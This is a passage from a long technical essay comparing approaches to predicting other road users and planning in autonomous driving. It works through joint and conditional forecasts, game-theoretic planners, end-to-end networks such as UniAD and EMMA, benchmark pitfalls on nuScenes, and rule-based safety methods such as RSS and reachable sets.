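The number of combinations is also a problem. At a microsecond each, checking the 1.7 million combinations for eight agents against a single candidate path would take a planner 1.7 s, and the ego car in the driveway scene reaches the driveway in 2 s. In their review *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving*, Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) call it cumbersome to search for the realistic combinations with hand-written rules or joint optimization. A forecaster that estimates the joint distribution directly doesn't need to list every combination.

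### Building the future step by step

A language model generates text one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on those before it. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from Waymo, applies the same method to traffic. It predicts one small movement for every agent at each half-second step.

Each movement comes from a fixed list of motion tokens. A token has one of 13 values for each of the two directions on the ground, which gives 13² = 169 tokens. The values describe how the movement changes from the previous step, and zero means the agent repeats its last movement. This keeps the list short, because a vehicle's speed changes little in half a second. An 8-second future takes 16 tokens per agent. For the creeping car, "pulls out" would be a series of tokens that lengthen its steps, and "waits" would be a series that shortens them until the car stops.

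If S is the scene, Aₜ is the set of all agents' tokens at step *t*, and aₜⁿ is the token of agent *n*, the probability of a joint future is

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Πₜ p(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

p(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S) = Πₙ p(aₜⁿ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

The first equation holds for any sequence. The second assumes that, given everything all the agents have done so far, their next tokens are independent. Seff and colleagues justify this with human reaction times. A driver generally needs at least 500 ms to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes, so nobody can respond to another driver's choice within the same step.

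In the merge, suppose that both cars choose at random at each step whether to go or yield until one goes and the other yields, and that they then keep those choices. After the first step, there is a 50% chance that they are still in conflict and a 25% chance that both are going, just as with separate forecasts. Because each later choice can take the previous ones into account, the chance of a conflict halves at every step. After 2 s it is about 6%, and the chance that both are going is 3%. A trained network should do better, because it can also learn that the car ahead usually goes first.

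The assumption leaves out coordination that does not come from drivers reacting to each other. Two drivers may have settled who goes first with a glance or a wave that the sensors did not record. A traffic light may also change after the forecast begins, and drivers in neighbouring lanes will respond to it in the same half-second. The network draws their tokens separately, so some sampled futures contain a step in which both cars set off or only one of them brakes. Later steps can correct this, but a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m in each half-second step.

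Training maximizes the probability of the recorded tokens, without anchors or a winner-takes-all rule. To make a forecast, Seff and colleagues sample up to 512 joint futures from each of several networks and group them into the six futures that Waymo's benchmark requires.

To measure the effect of interaction, MotionLM compares its forecaster with a version in which no agent's forecast can depend on the other agents' tokens. The forecast paths of two agents overlapped in 4.0% of cases without interaction and in 2.9% with it. On Waymo's test of interacting pairs, MotionLM reached an mAP of 0.218. The best earlier joint method reached 0.205, and MTR, which multiplies the probabilities of its separate forecasts, reached 0.204. The gain is modest, and part of it may come from combining several networks. Pairs are much harder to forecast than single agents because a joint future has to be right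 about both agents at once. MotionLM's miss rate was 11% on the main task and 41% on pairs. Fewer teams attempt the pairs task, and in 2023 its Waymo leaderboard had 14 published entries, compared with 71 for separate forecasts.

### Conditional forecasts

A joint forecast for the merge still only assigns equal probability to each outcome. The planner needs a prediction of what the other driver will do if the ego car goes. A conditional forecast is meant to provide this as the distribution p(s_B | s_A, x), where s_B is the other agent's future, s_A is the ego car's candidate path and x is the scene.

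Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network to make such forecasts from recorded traffic. For each scene they picked a vehicle at random, gave the network that vehicle's recorded future as if it were a plan, and trained the network to predict what the surrounding vehicles did. In 5% of cases they left the plan out so the network could also make marginal forecasts. The training data covered 19 million scenes, or 18 years of continuous driving.

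When the network was given one vehicle's future, its average error for the other vehicles, weighted by the forecast probabilities, fell 10%, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m. The error of the closest of its six trajectories fell only 3%, which suggests that the extra information mostly helped the network rank futures it already predicted. On the older Argoverse benchmark, the error of the closest trajectory fell just 0.8%.

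The difference between conditional and marginal forecasts also shows which agents matter to each other. Tolstaya and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(s_A) = Σ p(s_B | s_A) log [p(s_B | s_A) / p(s_B)]

The sum runs over B's possible futures. Averaging D over A's possible futures gives the mutual information, which they use as an interactivity score. In the merge, learning that A goes raises the probability that B yields from ½ to 1, so the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The score is zero for two cars that ignore each other.

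A planner could use the interactivity score to decide which agents to forecast in detail. Tolstaya and colleagues removed all but a few vehicles from each scene and forecast the self-driving car's path from those that remained. Choosing vehicles by interactivity worked better than choosing the nearest ones when they kept up to four, but choosing the nearest worked better for larger numbers. In another test, the network forecast the self-driving car better when it treated the less interactive vehicles as background, provided that it still forecast at least the three most interactive. Three agents with six modes each have only 216 combinations of modes.

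### The trap in "if I go, they yield"

Conditional forecasts learned from recordings can mislead a planner, because the recorded drivers were also reacting. Suppose 100 recordings show a car approaching a driveway from which another car is creeping out, and all of them look the same at the moment of the forecast. In the next second, 60 of the creeping drivers stop, and the approaching driver holds speed every time. The other 40 keep rolling. In those cases, the approaching driver brakes 36 times and holds speed 4 times, and in 2 of those 4 the creeping driver then stops and waits.

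A conditional forecaster learns from the 64 recordings in which the approaching car held its speed. The creeping driver waited in 62 of them, so the forecaster estimates a 3% chance that the driver will pull out if the ego car holds speed. But an ego car that holds speed regardless of what the driver does will also meet the 40 drivers in every 100 who keep rolling. If half of them give up and wait, as in the recordings, the other 20 pull out, and the true risk is 20%. Under the penalties assigned to the driveway scene, the ego car should hold speed if the risk is 3% but ease off if it is 20%.

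*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) describes the mistake as confusing observation with intervention, a distinction from the theory of causality. A conditional forecast gives the other driver's behaviour in cases where a car was seen to follow the path. The planner needs the behaviour that results when the ego car follows the path regardless of what the other driver does. In effect, the conditional forecast assumes that the other driver knows the plan in advance.

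A simulation of two cars heading for the same point showed how a conditional forecast can be wrong about other drivers' reactions. Each car started 15 m from the point, with the human-driven car travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human would arrive first and had priority. The robot car then accelerated at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s, which would get it there in 1.75 s, almost at the same time as the human. The conditional forecast, based on simulations in which both cars followed a standard model of human driving, was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot car carried out the manoeuvre in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise began to brake much later than forecast. This is probably because, under the driving model, a car without priority rarely accelerates so hard unless the other has already slowed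 down, so the forecast mostly reflected cases in which the human was already slowing.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the error in a real forecaster, Trajectron++. They split the ego car's 6-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds. What the ego car does after 2 seconds can't influence what others do before then, so the two later parts should contribute nothing. Each contributed about a third as much as the first. When the researchers blocked the input that gave the network the whole plan at once, the later parts' contributions fell to zero.

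The average effect was small, about 1 cm in the position after 2 s, perhaps because most recorded traffic involves little interaction. It could be much larger in the few scenes where a planner depends on the forecast. Ordinary scores don't reveal the problem and can even be better for the faulty version. Compared with a forecaster that received no plan, the faulty version improved the likelihood score by 13% and the corrected one by 5%. Seff and colleagues found the same pattern in MotionLM. Giving the network another agent's whole future raised soft mAP by 8.2%, while revealing that future step by step raised it by 3.7%. In their example, an ego car has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind usually moves off because the car in front has moved. A forecaster that reverses this cause and effect will expect the car in front to drive away as soon as the ego car starts, and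 the ego car will run into it.

Step-by-step forecasting removes this error, because the planner can fix the ego car's tokens and let the others respond to each one only after it happens. In the driveway example, this would give the correct 20%. But the estimate that half of the rolling drivers give up would be based on the 4 recordings in which the approaching driver did not brake. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check for plans that differ too much from anything in the training data.

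Hidden causes can also mislead a forecaster that respects the order of events. Tolstaya and colleagues give an example in which two cars in parallel lanes slow because a light has changed. The forecaster could not distinguish this from one car slowing because of the other. Seff and colleagues likewise do not claim that their model learns causes.

### Planning as a game

Another approach is to calculate the other driver's response instead of learning it from how often people yielded in recordings. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, assume that the other driver is also pursuing goals, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding a collision, and will choose the best action available. If *x* is the current situation, u_E the ego car's plan, u_H the human's actions, and R_E and R_H their rewards, the calculation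 has two levels:

u_H*(x, u_E) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_E, u_H)

u_E* = argmax over u_E of R_E(x, u_E, u_H*(x, u_E))

The ego car works out the human's best response to each of its possible plans, then chooses the plan whose response suits it best. In game theory, this is a leader-follower game with the ego car as leader.

The human's reward, R_H, has to be learned from data. In work described in a chapter of the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), researchers collect demonstrations or preferences from people in a driving simulator and adjust the weights in the reward to match them. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain people's behaviour. It usually assumes that people are approximately rational, so that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R_H).

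The resulting behaviour is more assertive than ordinary defensive driving. In Sadigh and colleagues' example, a planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle merges behind it, while the game-based planner merges in front, predicting that the other driver will brake. The car also blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The optimization produced these manoeuvres without an engineer programming them. User studies suggested that people responded as intended.

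*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version in which the car also acts to learn about the other driver. The planner rewards actions that reduce its uncertainty about that person's driving style or attention. At an intersection, for example, the car inches forward to see whether it can go. This improves on watching passively, because an attentive driver and a distracted one may look the same until they have to respond to something.

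The main objection is that the plan depends on people giving way. Suppose the driver in the driveway gets a reward of 0 for waiting, 2 for pulling out in front of a car that is braking, and −10 for pulling out in front of one that holds its speed. If the ego car holds its speed, the approximately rational driver pulls out with probability e⁻¹⁰/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 1 in 22,000. If the ego car's penalty is 3 for braking and 100 for a collision, holding speed looks much better. But braking is better if more than 3% of drivers pull out anyway, and a driver whose view is blocked by a hedge can't take the ego car's speed into account. The model covers people who see the ego car and occasionally choose badly, but not those who haven't seen it, who are the main danger.

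The formula for u_H* also makes the human's response depend on the ego car's whole plan, which again assumes that the driver knows the plan in advance. Replanning many times a second reduces the risk, since the ego car can abandon a merge when the other driver does not slow down, but only while it still has room to brake. A car that gains time by making others brake is also a nuisance, even if nobody gets hurt. One remedy is to add a penalty to R_E for inconveniencing the other driver, so that the ego car merges in front only when the inconvenience is small.

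### One model for forecasting and planning

The step-by-step method can include the ego car as one of the agents. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained such models at Waymo, mainly to study how their quality grows with data and computing power. Each model forecasts eight agents together for 11 s, using the same factorization as MotionLM. The forecast of the ego car's path, given its route, serves as its plan. Each sample is one consistent future for all eight agents, which avoids having to check a long list of combinations.

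MotionLM encodes the scene once for each agent it forecasts, from that agent's point of view. Baniodeh and colleagues encode it once, in coordinates centred on the ego car, and all eight agents share the result. They trained their model on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers and excluded any driving done by the software. The model therefore learns the ego car's behaviour from careful human drivers, including how they edge into a gap and when they give up.

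A planner can misuse such a model by sampling many joint futures and picking the one it scores highest. In the merge, half of the samples have the ego car going and the other driver yielding. A planner that always picks one of these will always go, although the other driver intended to go first in half of the cases. Choosing a joint future also means choosing the other driver's behaviour, which the ego car doesn't control. To find out whether going is safe, the planner has to fix the ego car's tokens, sample the others' responses again and count how often they yield. With 20 candidate paths and 100 samples each, this takes 2,000 simulated futures every time the car replans, and more if the plan can branch.

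Coupling forecasting with planning also changes what counts as a good forecast. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually develop forecasters without a planner, and that a better forecaster does not necessarily improve the whole system. They recommend training the modules together, so that errors in the plan also help correct the forecaster. A forecaster trained this way could learn to tell whether a car in the ego car's path will pull out or wait, and give less weight to the exact position of a car that is driving away.

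## Third view: learn to drive without a separate forecast

Once engineers train the forecaster and the planner together, they no longer need a list of trajectories to connect the two. In an end-to-end system, a network takes in sensor data and returns the ego car's path or its steering and acceleration. During training, engineers use errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part of the network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, which can still have modules. Companies that train this way therefore disagree about how much of the old structure to keep, including the forecast.

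### What a list of trajectories leaves out

In a modular system, each module passes on only the information its engineers chose to include. The Waymo benchmark's record of the creeping car omits the driver's gaze and the angle of the front wheels, and it is too short to show that the driver has already hesitated twice. The six predicted paths a planner would receive can't represent these cues either.

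Such cues can greatly improve the ego car's decisions. Suppose 100 cars creep out of driveways with identical tracks, and 20 of them pull out. The front wheels point towards the road in 18 of those 20 cases, and in 8 of the 80 cases where the driver waits. A forecaster that receives only tracks will estimate a 20% risk every time. Under the penalties used earlier for the driveway scene, the ego car will ease off, with an average penalty of 2.8. A system that also uses the wheels will estimate a risk of 69% when they are turned (18 of 26) and 3% when they are straight (2 of 74). The ego car will then brake at once when the wheels are turned and hold its speed when they are straight, which lowers the average penalty to 1.4.

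Engineers could add wheel angle to the list, but they would also have to think of every other useful cue. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued similarly in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). He called the interface between perception and planning ill-defined and lossy, partly because it is hard to pass uncertainty from one stage to the next. He showed a recording of a Tesla that waited for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, and another of a Tesla that reversed and drove around some geese that stayed put. In a third, a car ahead spun out on a highway, and the Tesla was braking at about 4 m/s² before that car hit the barrier and bounced back. Tesla chose these recordings, so they don't show how often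 its network responds this well.

Elluswamy also argued that people's preferences are hard to write as code. A car should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but a human driver will use it to avoid a puddle when the road is clear. This is an argument against hand-written penalties in the planner, and a learned planner that takes forecasts as input would solve the problem equally well.

Other researchers focus on how well a system scales. In *EMMA*, a paper from Waymo, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that interfaces between modules, designed by experts for particular scenarios, may not adapt to new environments. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that errors compound from one module to the next and that each module pursues its own objective. Wayve says its single network adapts more easily to new cities.

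Engineers can address the loss of information without dropping the forecast, by letting the network learn what to record about each agent and predicting the agent's future from that record. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's cars do this, with a learned list of numbers for each object that might include the position of a pedestrian's head and arms. More input also gives a network more chances to learn from coincidences. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input to a Tesla is about two billion tokens, from which the network must produce two, for steering and acceleration. Tesla selects rare and varied recordings from its fleet to keep the network from relying on coincidences.

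### UniAD: a forecast inside the network

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, kept all the usual stages but joined them in one network, UniAD. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the images from the car's cameras into a single grid of features that covers the surroundings as seen from above.
2. A tracking stage keeps a query for each agent from one moment to the next, and another for the ego car. A mapping stage produces queries for lanes, dividers and crossings.
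3. A forecasting stage combines each agent's query with those of the other agents and the map, and predicts several trajectories for every agent in one pass. It starts from clustered endpoints, much as MTR does. The ego car's query takes part in the exchange.
4. An occupancy stage predicts which cells of the grid each agent will cover at each future step.
5. The planner combines the ego car's query with a command (left, right or forward), gathers details from the grid, and produces a path.

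The planner uses the ego car's query rather than the forecast trajectories. That query has already exchanged information with the other agents' queries, so if the encoder has captured the angle of the creeping car's wheels, that information can reach the planner even if no engineer specified it as a feature.

Such a network typically learns from a sum of losses:

L = L_plan + Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ

L_plan measures the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Each Lᵢ is the loss for an intermediate task, such as tracking or forecasting, and λᵢ is its weight. A system with no intermediate tasks has only the L_plan term. Hu and colleagues train the perception stages first and then everything together, which they found more stable.

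When the car drives, a last step moves the planned path away from cells that the network expects other agents to occupy. If τ̂ is the planned path and Ô the predicted occupancy, this step looks for the path τ that minimizes

λ_c ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ_o Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

where D is large when the path passes close to an occupied cell at time *t*, and λ_c and λ_o set the balance between the two terms.

To find out what each stage contributes, Hu and colleagues trained versions without some of the stages. They tested these open-loop on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes, and counted a collision when the planned path overlapped another agent's recorded position.

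| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| With tracking, mapping and trajectory forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| With occupancy forecasts as well | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All five tasks as separate branches | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

Tracking, mapping and trajectory forecasting together reduced collisions by only 7%, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of that came from the forecasts. The occupancy forecasts reduced collisions by a further 40%. Adding tasks doesn't help by itself. In the last row, where the five tasks shared an encoder but didn't feed into one another, the plan was worse than with no extra tasks.

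Part of the gain from occupancy forecasts comes with more paths that hit the edge of the road, which the table doesn't show. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the published network with and without the step that moves the path away from occupied cells. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the share of paths that hit the edge of the road from 1.7% to 7.8%, because the formula above has a penalty for other agents but none for kerbs.

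### EMMA: one model that writes out a path

EMMA goes further and replaces the stages with a single large model. Hwang and colleagues started from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for text and images, and trained it further on recorded driving. The model receives video from cameras all around the car, a routing command such as "turn left", and the ego car's recent positions written as plain text. It writes the ego car's future positions as decimal numbers. Training this basic form requires no human labels or detailed map.

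Hwang and colleagues also trained EMMA to write its reasons in four parts: a description of the scene, the positions of the objects that matter, what those objects are doing and may do next, and a general decision. In the driveway scene, it might write that the weather is clear, that a car is at a certain position ahead on the right, that this car is creeping forward and may pull out, and that the ego car should slow down. The third part is a forecast in words. Hwang and colleagues produced the training texts automatically, using conventional perception and forecasting models to pick out the important agents.

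On Waymo's internal data, describing the scene in general did not improve planning over the version without reasons. Identifying the important objects improved it by 1.5%, and stating a decision improved it by 3.0%. Doing both improved it by 5.7%. Adding descriptions of behaviour raised this to 6.7%, so the forecast in words contributed about one percentage point.

EMMA also did well against dedicated forecasters, though much of its advantage came from data. Hwang and colleagues adapted MotionLM and Wayformer to predict the ego car's own path and measured how far each system's path was from the human driver's over 5 s. Trained on the same driving data, EMMA had an error of 0.68 m, compared with 0.70 m for MotionLM and 0.63 m for Wayformer. Training EMMA first on 203,000 hours of Waymo's own driving reduced its error to 0.61 m, and adding the written reasons reduced it to 0.54 m. The comparison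 put EMMA at a disadvantage in one respect, because the other two systems received tracks and maps produced offline, largely from lidar.

Hwang and colleagues list three obstacles to using EMMA in a car. It can't combine camera images with lidar or radar, which limits how accurately it estimates distance. It needs more computing power than conventional models. Testing it in closed loop also requires realistic simulated video, which takes a lot of computing power to produce.

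NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) develops the same idea, mainly for rare situations. A language and vision model first writes an explanation that links causes in the scene to a driving decision. A separate decoder then generates a path the car can physically follow, so the system doesn't have to write out positions as text. NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to make the explanation and the path agree.

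### What is on the road in 2026

Waymo, the largest driverless service, still forecasts other road users. Its cars had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The service operates in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to the news site Electrek.

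Waymo trains its system end to end but keeps it divided into several parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features, and a slower model, trained with Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a third network, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the ego car's path. A separate layer of software in the car then checks the path. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists both "agent predictions" and driving actions among the decoder's outputs.

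Tesla's Elluswamy describes a more uniform design, in which one network takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, with no explicit perception stage. The network can also predict occupied space, traffic lights and road boundaries. His examples did not include other agents' trajectories, although a network that brakes before a spinning car rebounds must be predicting its motion in some form. Tesla's driverless service is much smaller than Waymo's. Electrek reports that it started in Austin with human safety monitors in the cars, and Elluswamy said in early 2026 that the cars there were running without a safety driver.

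Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Waabi with Tesla and Wayve. In it, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has experience to support this claim, but it is also defending its own product. Its cars differ from Tesla's in both sensors and networks, so the gap in deployment doesn't show that keeping the forecast made the difference.

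### A test that needs no cameras

Much of the published evidence for end-to-end driving came from open-loop tests on nuScenes. Li and colleagues showed how little those tests measured. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received only the ego car's velocity, acceleration and heading and the driving command, with no camera images, map or information about other agents. They scored it with the same code as UniAD and VAD, a system similar to UniAD that represents lanes and agents as line segments. In every system in the table except the last, the planner received the ego car's speed directly.

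| System | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate | Paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.9% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.6% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.5% |
| VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.7% |
| UniAD without the ego car's speed | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.9% |

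On the two standard scores, Ego-MLP matched both full systems. VAD's perception failed completely when the images were blank, but its planned path hardly changed. When Li and colleagues gave VAD half the true speed, the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.37 m to 3.19 m.

The reason is that nearly 74% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. Suppose a human driver passes the creeping car at a steady 15 m/s in 29 of 30 recordings and brakes at 3.75 m/s² in the other. A network that always continues at the same speed is exactly right in the 29 recordings and 16.9 m off after 3 s in the other. Its average error at 3 s is 0.56 m, about the same as Ego-MLP's 0.59 m, even though it would hit every car that pulled out.

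This casts more doubt on the evidence than on the design. UniAD's ablation used the same dataset, so the small gain from its trajectory forecasts may reflect nuScenes as much as the value of forecasting. EMMA's average error of 0.32 m on nuScenes was the best for a system without extra training data, but only 3 cm lower than that of a network with no camera input.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that intermediate tasks matter more in harder traffic. They built a simple camera-based planner without perception labels or forecasts, then added a mapping task. With mapping, the collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89% over the whole test but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns, which make up about 13% of the scenes. Mapping also reduced the share of paths that hit the road edge from 4.3% to 2.6%.

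Newer benchmarks aim to measure how well a system drives rather than how closely it matches one recording. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes three of them. NAVSIM uses real sensor recordings in a simulation where other traffic doesn't react. Bench2Drive lets the system drive in a simulator, so a network that ignored a car pulling out would hit it. WOD-E2E, from Waymo, concentrates on rare situations and includes human raters' preferences between paths. Tesla tests new networks by replaying past failures in generated video from all eight cameras, and it can alter a scene so that another vehicle cuts in. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest part of the work, because a network can do very well in an open-loop test and still drive badly.

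### Finding the fault

When a car brakes unnecessarily, a network that outputs only a path leaves engineers with no forecast to check. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, finds that errors are easier to trace in modular systems. Engineers need to find errors before an accident too, because a company must show that its cars are safe. With separate parts, they can check one against known facts, such as whether the perception network found every object in a scene. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single model like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

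Elluswamy replies that an end-to-end network can still produce things to inspect. Engineers can prompt Tesla's network for a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, or ask it in plain language why it made a decision. These outputs help engineers find out what information the network has, but its driving need not depend on that information. When VAD was given blank images, its perception outputs became useless, yet it planned a far better path than an engineer looking at those outputs would have expected. A network can also show the creeping car correctly and still plan a path that ignores it.

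Written reasons have the same weakness. Hwang and colleagues found that EMMA did about equally well whether it wrote its reasons before or after the path. Writing them afterward lets the car skip the text in an emergency, but those reasons can't have influenced the path, so they are poor evidence of why the model chose it. *Alpamayo-R1* addresses this by using reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reasons and the actions, though agreement still doesn't prove that the reasons caused the actions.

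*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* distinguishes intermediate tasks used only in training from those whose outputs remain available while the car drives. A safety check can use an internal forecast of the creeping car only if that forecast remains available. Waymo keeps explicit objects and road elements so that its separate layer can test a path before the car follows it. Wayve's published diagram also contains a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. A safety check needs to cover all the ways a path can go wrong. UniAD's final step used an internal forecast to avoid other vehicles, but this also sent more of its paths into the kerb.

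## Fourth view: limit the car's behaviour instead of relying on a forecast

A safety check needs assumptions about what other road users might do, but those assumptions do not have to come from a neural network. In the fourth view, engineers specify the worst behaviour they can reasonably expect from other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. The autonomous car may then take only actions that would be safe in that worst case.

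Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of Mobileye, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They want the ego car never to cause an accident and to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They took this aim from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They do not promise that the ego car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it.

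Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that test driving can't provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. A self-driving car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of getting through its first million hours without one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. The researchers want a rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. They estimate that showing this would take 30 billion miles, which engineers would have to drive again after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that. The thousandfold target is their own choice, though. By the same calculation, showing that a car matches human drivers would take about 30 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago.

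### A safe following distance

Suppose the car ahead is travelling at speed v_f and brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, at b_max. It travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The ego car, travelling behind it at v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at *a* during that time, so it covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa. It then brakes at b_min or harder, and needs at most another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) to stop. The safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if the difference is negative:

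d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Comparing the stopping points is enough, because once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The ego car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 m to stop. The gap it must keep depends on the braking rate assumed for the car ahead.

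| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Distance that car needs to stop | Gap the ego car must keep | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 28.1 m | 11.6 m | 0.78 s |
| 8 m/s² | 14.1 m | 25.7 m | 1.71 s |
| 10 m/s² | 11.3 m | 28.5 m | 1.90 s |
| No limit | 0 m | 39.8 m | 2.65 s |

The rows differ only in how quickly they assume the car ahead can stop, and that assumption more than triples the gap. If the ego car keeps 11.6 m and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², an ego car that does no more than the rule requires will hit it at about 10 m/s. In the slip-road example, traffic at 15 m/s kept 18 m between cars, which by this formula is safe only if nobody brakes harder than 5.2 m/s².

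Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high limit covers nearly everything that real drivers do, but makes the ego car very defensive. With no limit, the ego car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet roads or for robots that respond faster than people.

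RSS also prescribes what to do when a gap stops being safe, for example because another car has braked. The ego car has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof goes step by step in time. The ego car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking either restores it or stops the car without a collision. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) presents this kind of proof as the distinctive feature of RSS, which breaks safety down into conditions that engineers can check and prove. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. Such work can confirm the derivation, but it doesn't measure how hard drivers actually brake.

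The method also takes little compute. RSS calculates a limit on the ego car's acceleration for each agent separately, then applies the strictest one. Eight agents need eight calculations, compared with the 1.7 million combinations of separate forecasts.

### Right of way at the driveway

RSS also has rules against reckless cutting in, for areas with poor visibility, and for right of way, which drivers may not take unless others give it. Where two routes cross, the car on the priority route may drive normally as long as the other car could still stop before entering that route.

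The creeping car's front is 2.7 m from the ego car's lane and moving at 1 m/s. If its driver sped up at 2 m/s² for half a second and then braked at 4 m/s², the car would stop after 1.25 m. RSS therefore lets the ego car keep driving at 15 m/s, whatever probability a forecaster gives to the creeping car pulling out.

Suppose the driver does pull out, accelerating at a steady 2 m/s². After 0.4 s the other car is no longer guaranteed to stop short of the lane, and by 0.9 s its driver should have begun to brake. If the driver doesn't, another RSS rule requires the ego car to avoid the accident if it can do so without causing another one. The ego car is now 16.5 m away and has to brake immediately at 6.8 m/s². If it hits the other car anyway, the other driver is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept the same result for a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when a car is too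 close to stop. RSS limits what the ego car can be blamed for, which is not always the same as limiting collisions.

### Reachable sets

Matthias Althoff's group calculates everywhere another road user could go and keeps the ego car's path clear of all those places. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a test of an early version on a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* (Althoff and Magdici) explains why the method doesn't use probabilities. A probabilistic forecast can give the chance of a collision but can't prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free, whereas a set of all reachable positions can, provided that the assumptions behind it hold.

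*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes the full method. If an agent at x₀ has velocity v₀ and can accelerate in any direction at up to *a*, then after *t* seconds it must be inside a circle with centre x₀ + v₀t and radius ½at². A second set comes from the lanes the agent may use, the speed limit plus 20%, engine power and a ban on reversing. Other sets come from the turning circle, right of way, and the distance that drivers must keep from the ego car. The agent must be in all of these sets, so the prediction is their overlap. Forgetting a traffic rule can make the predicted area too large but not too small.

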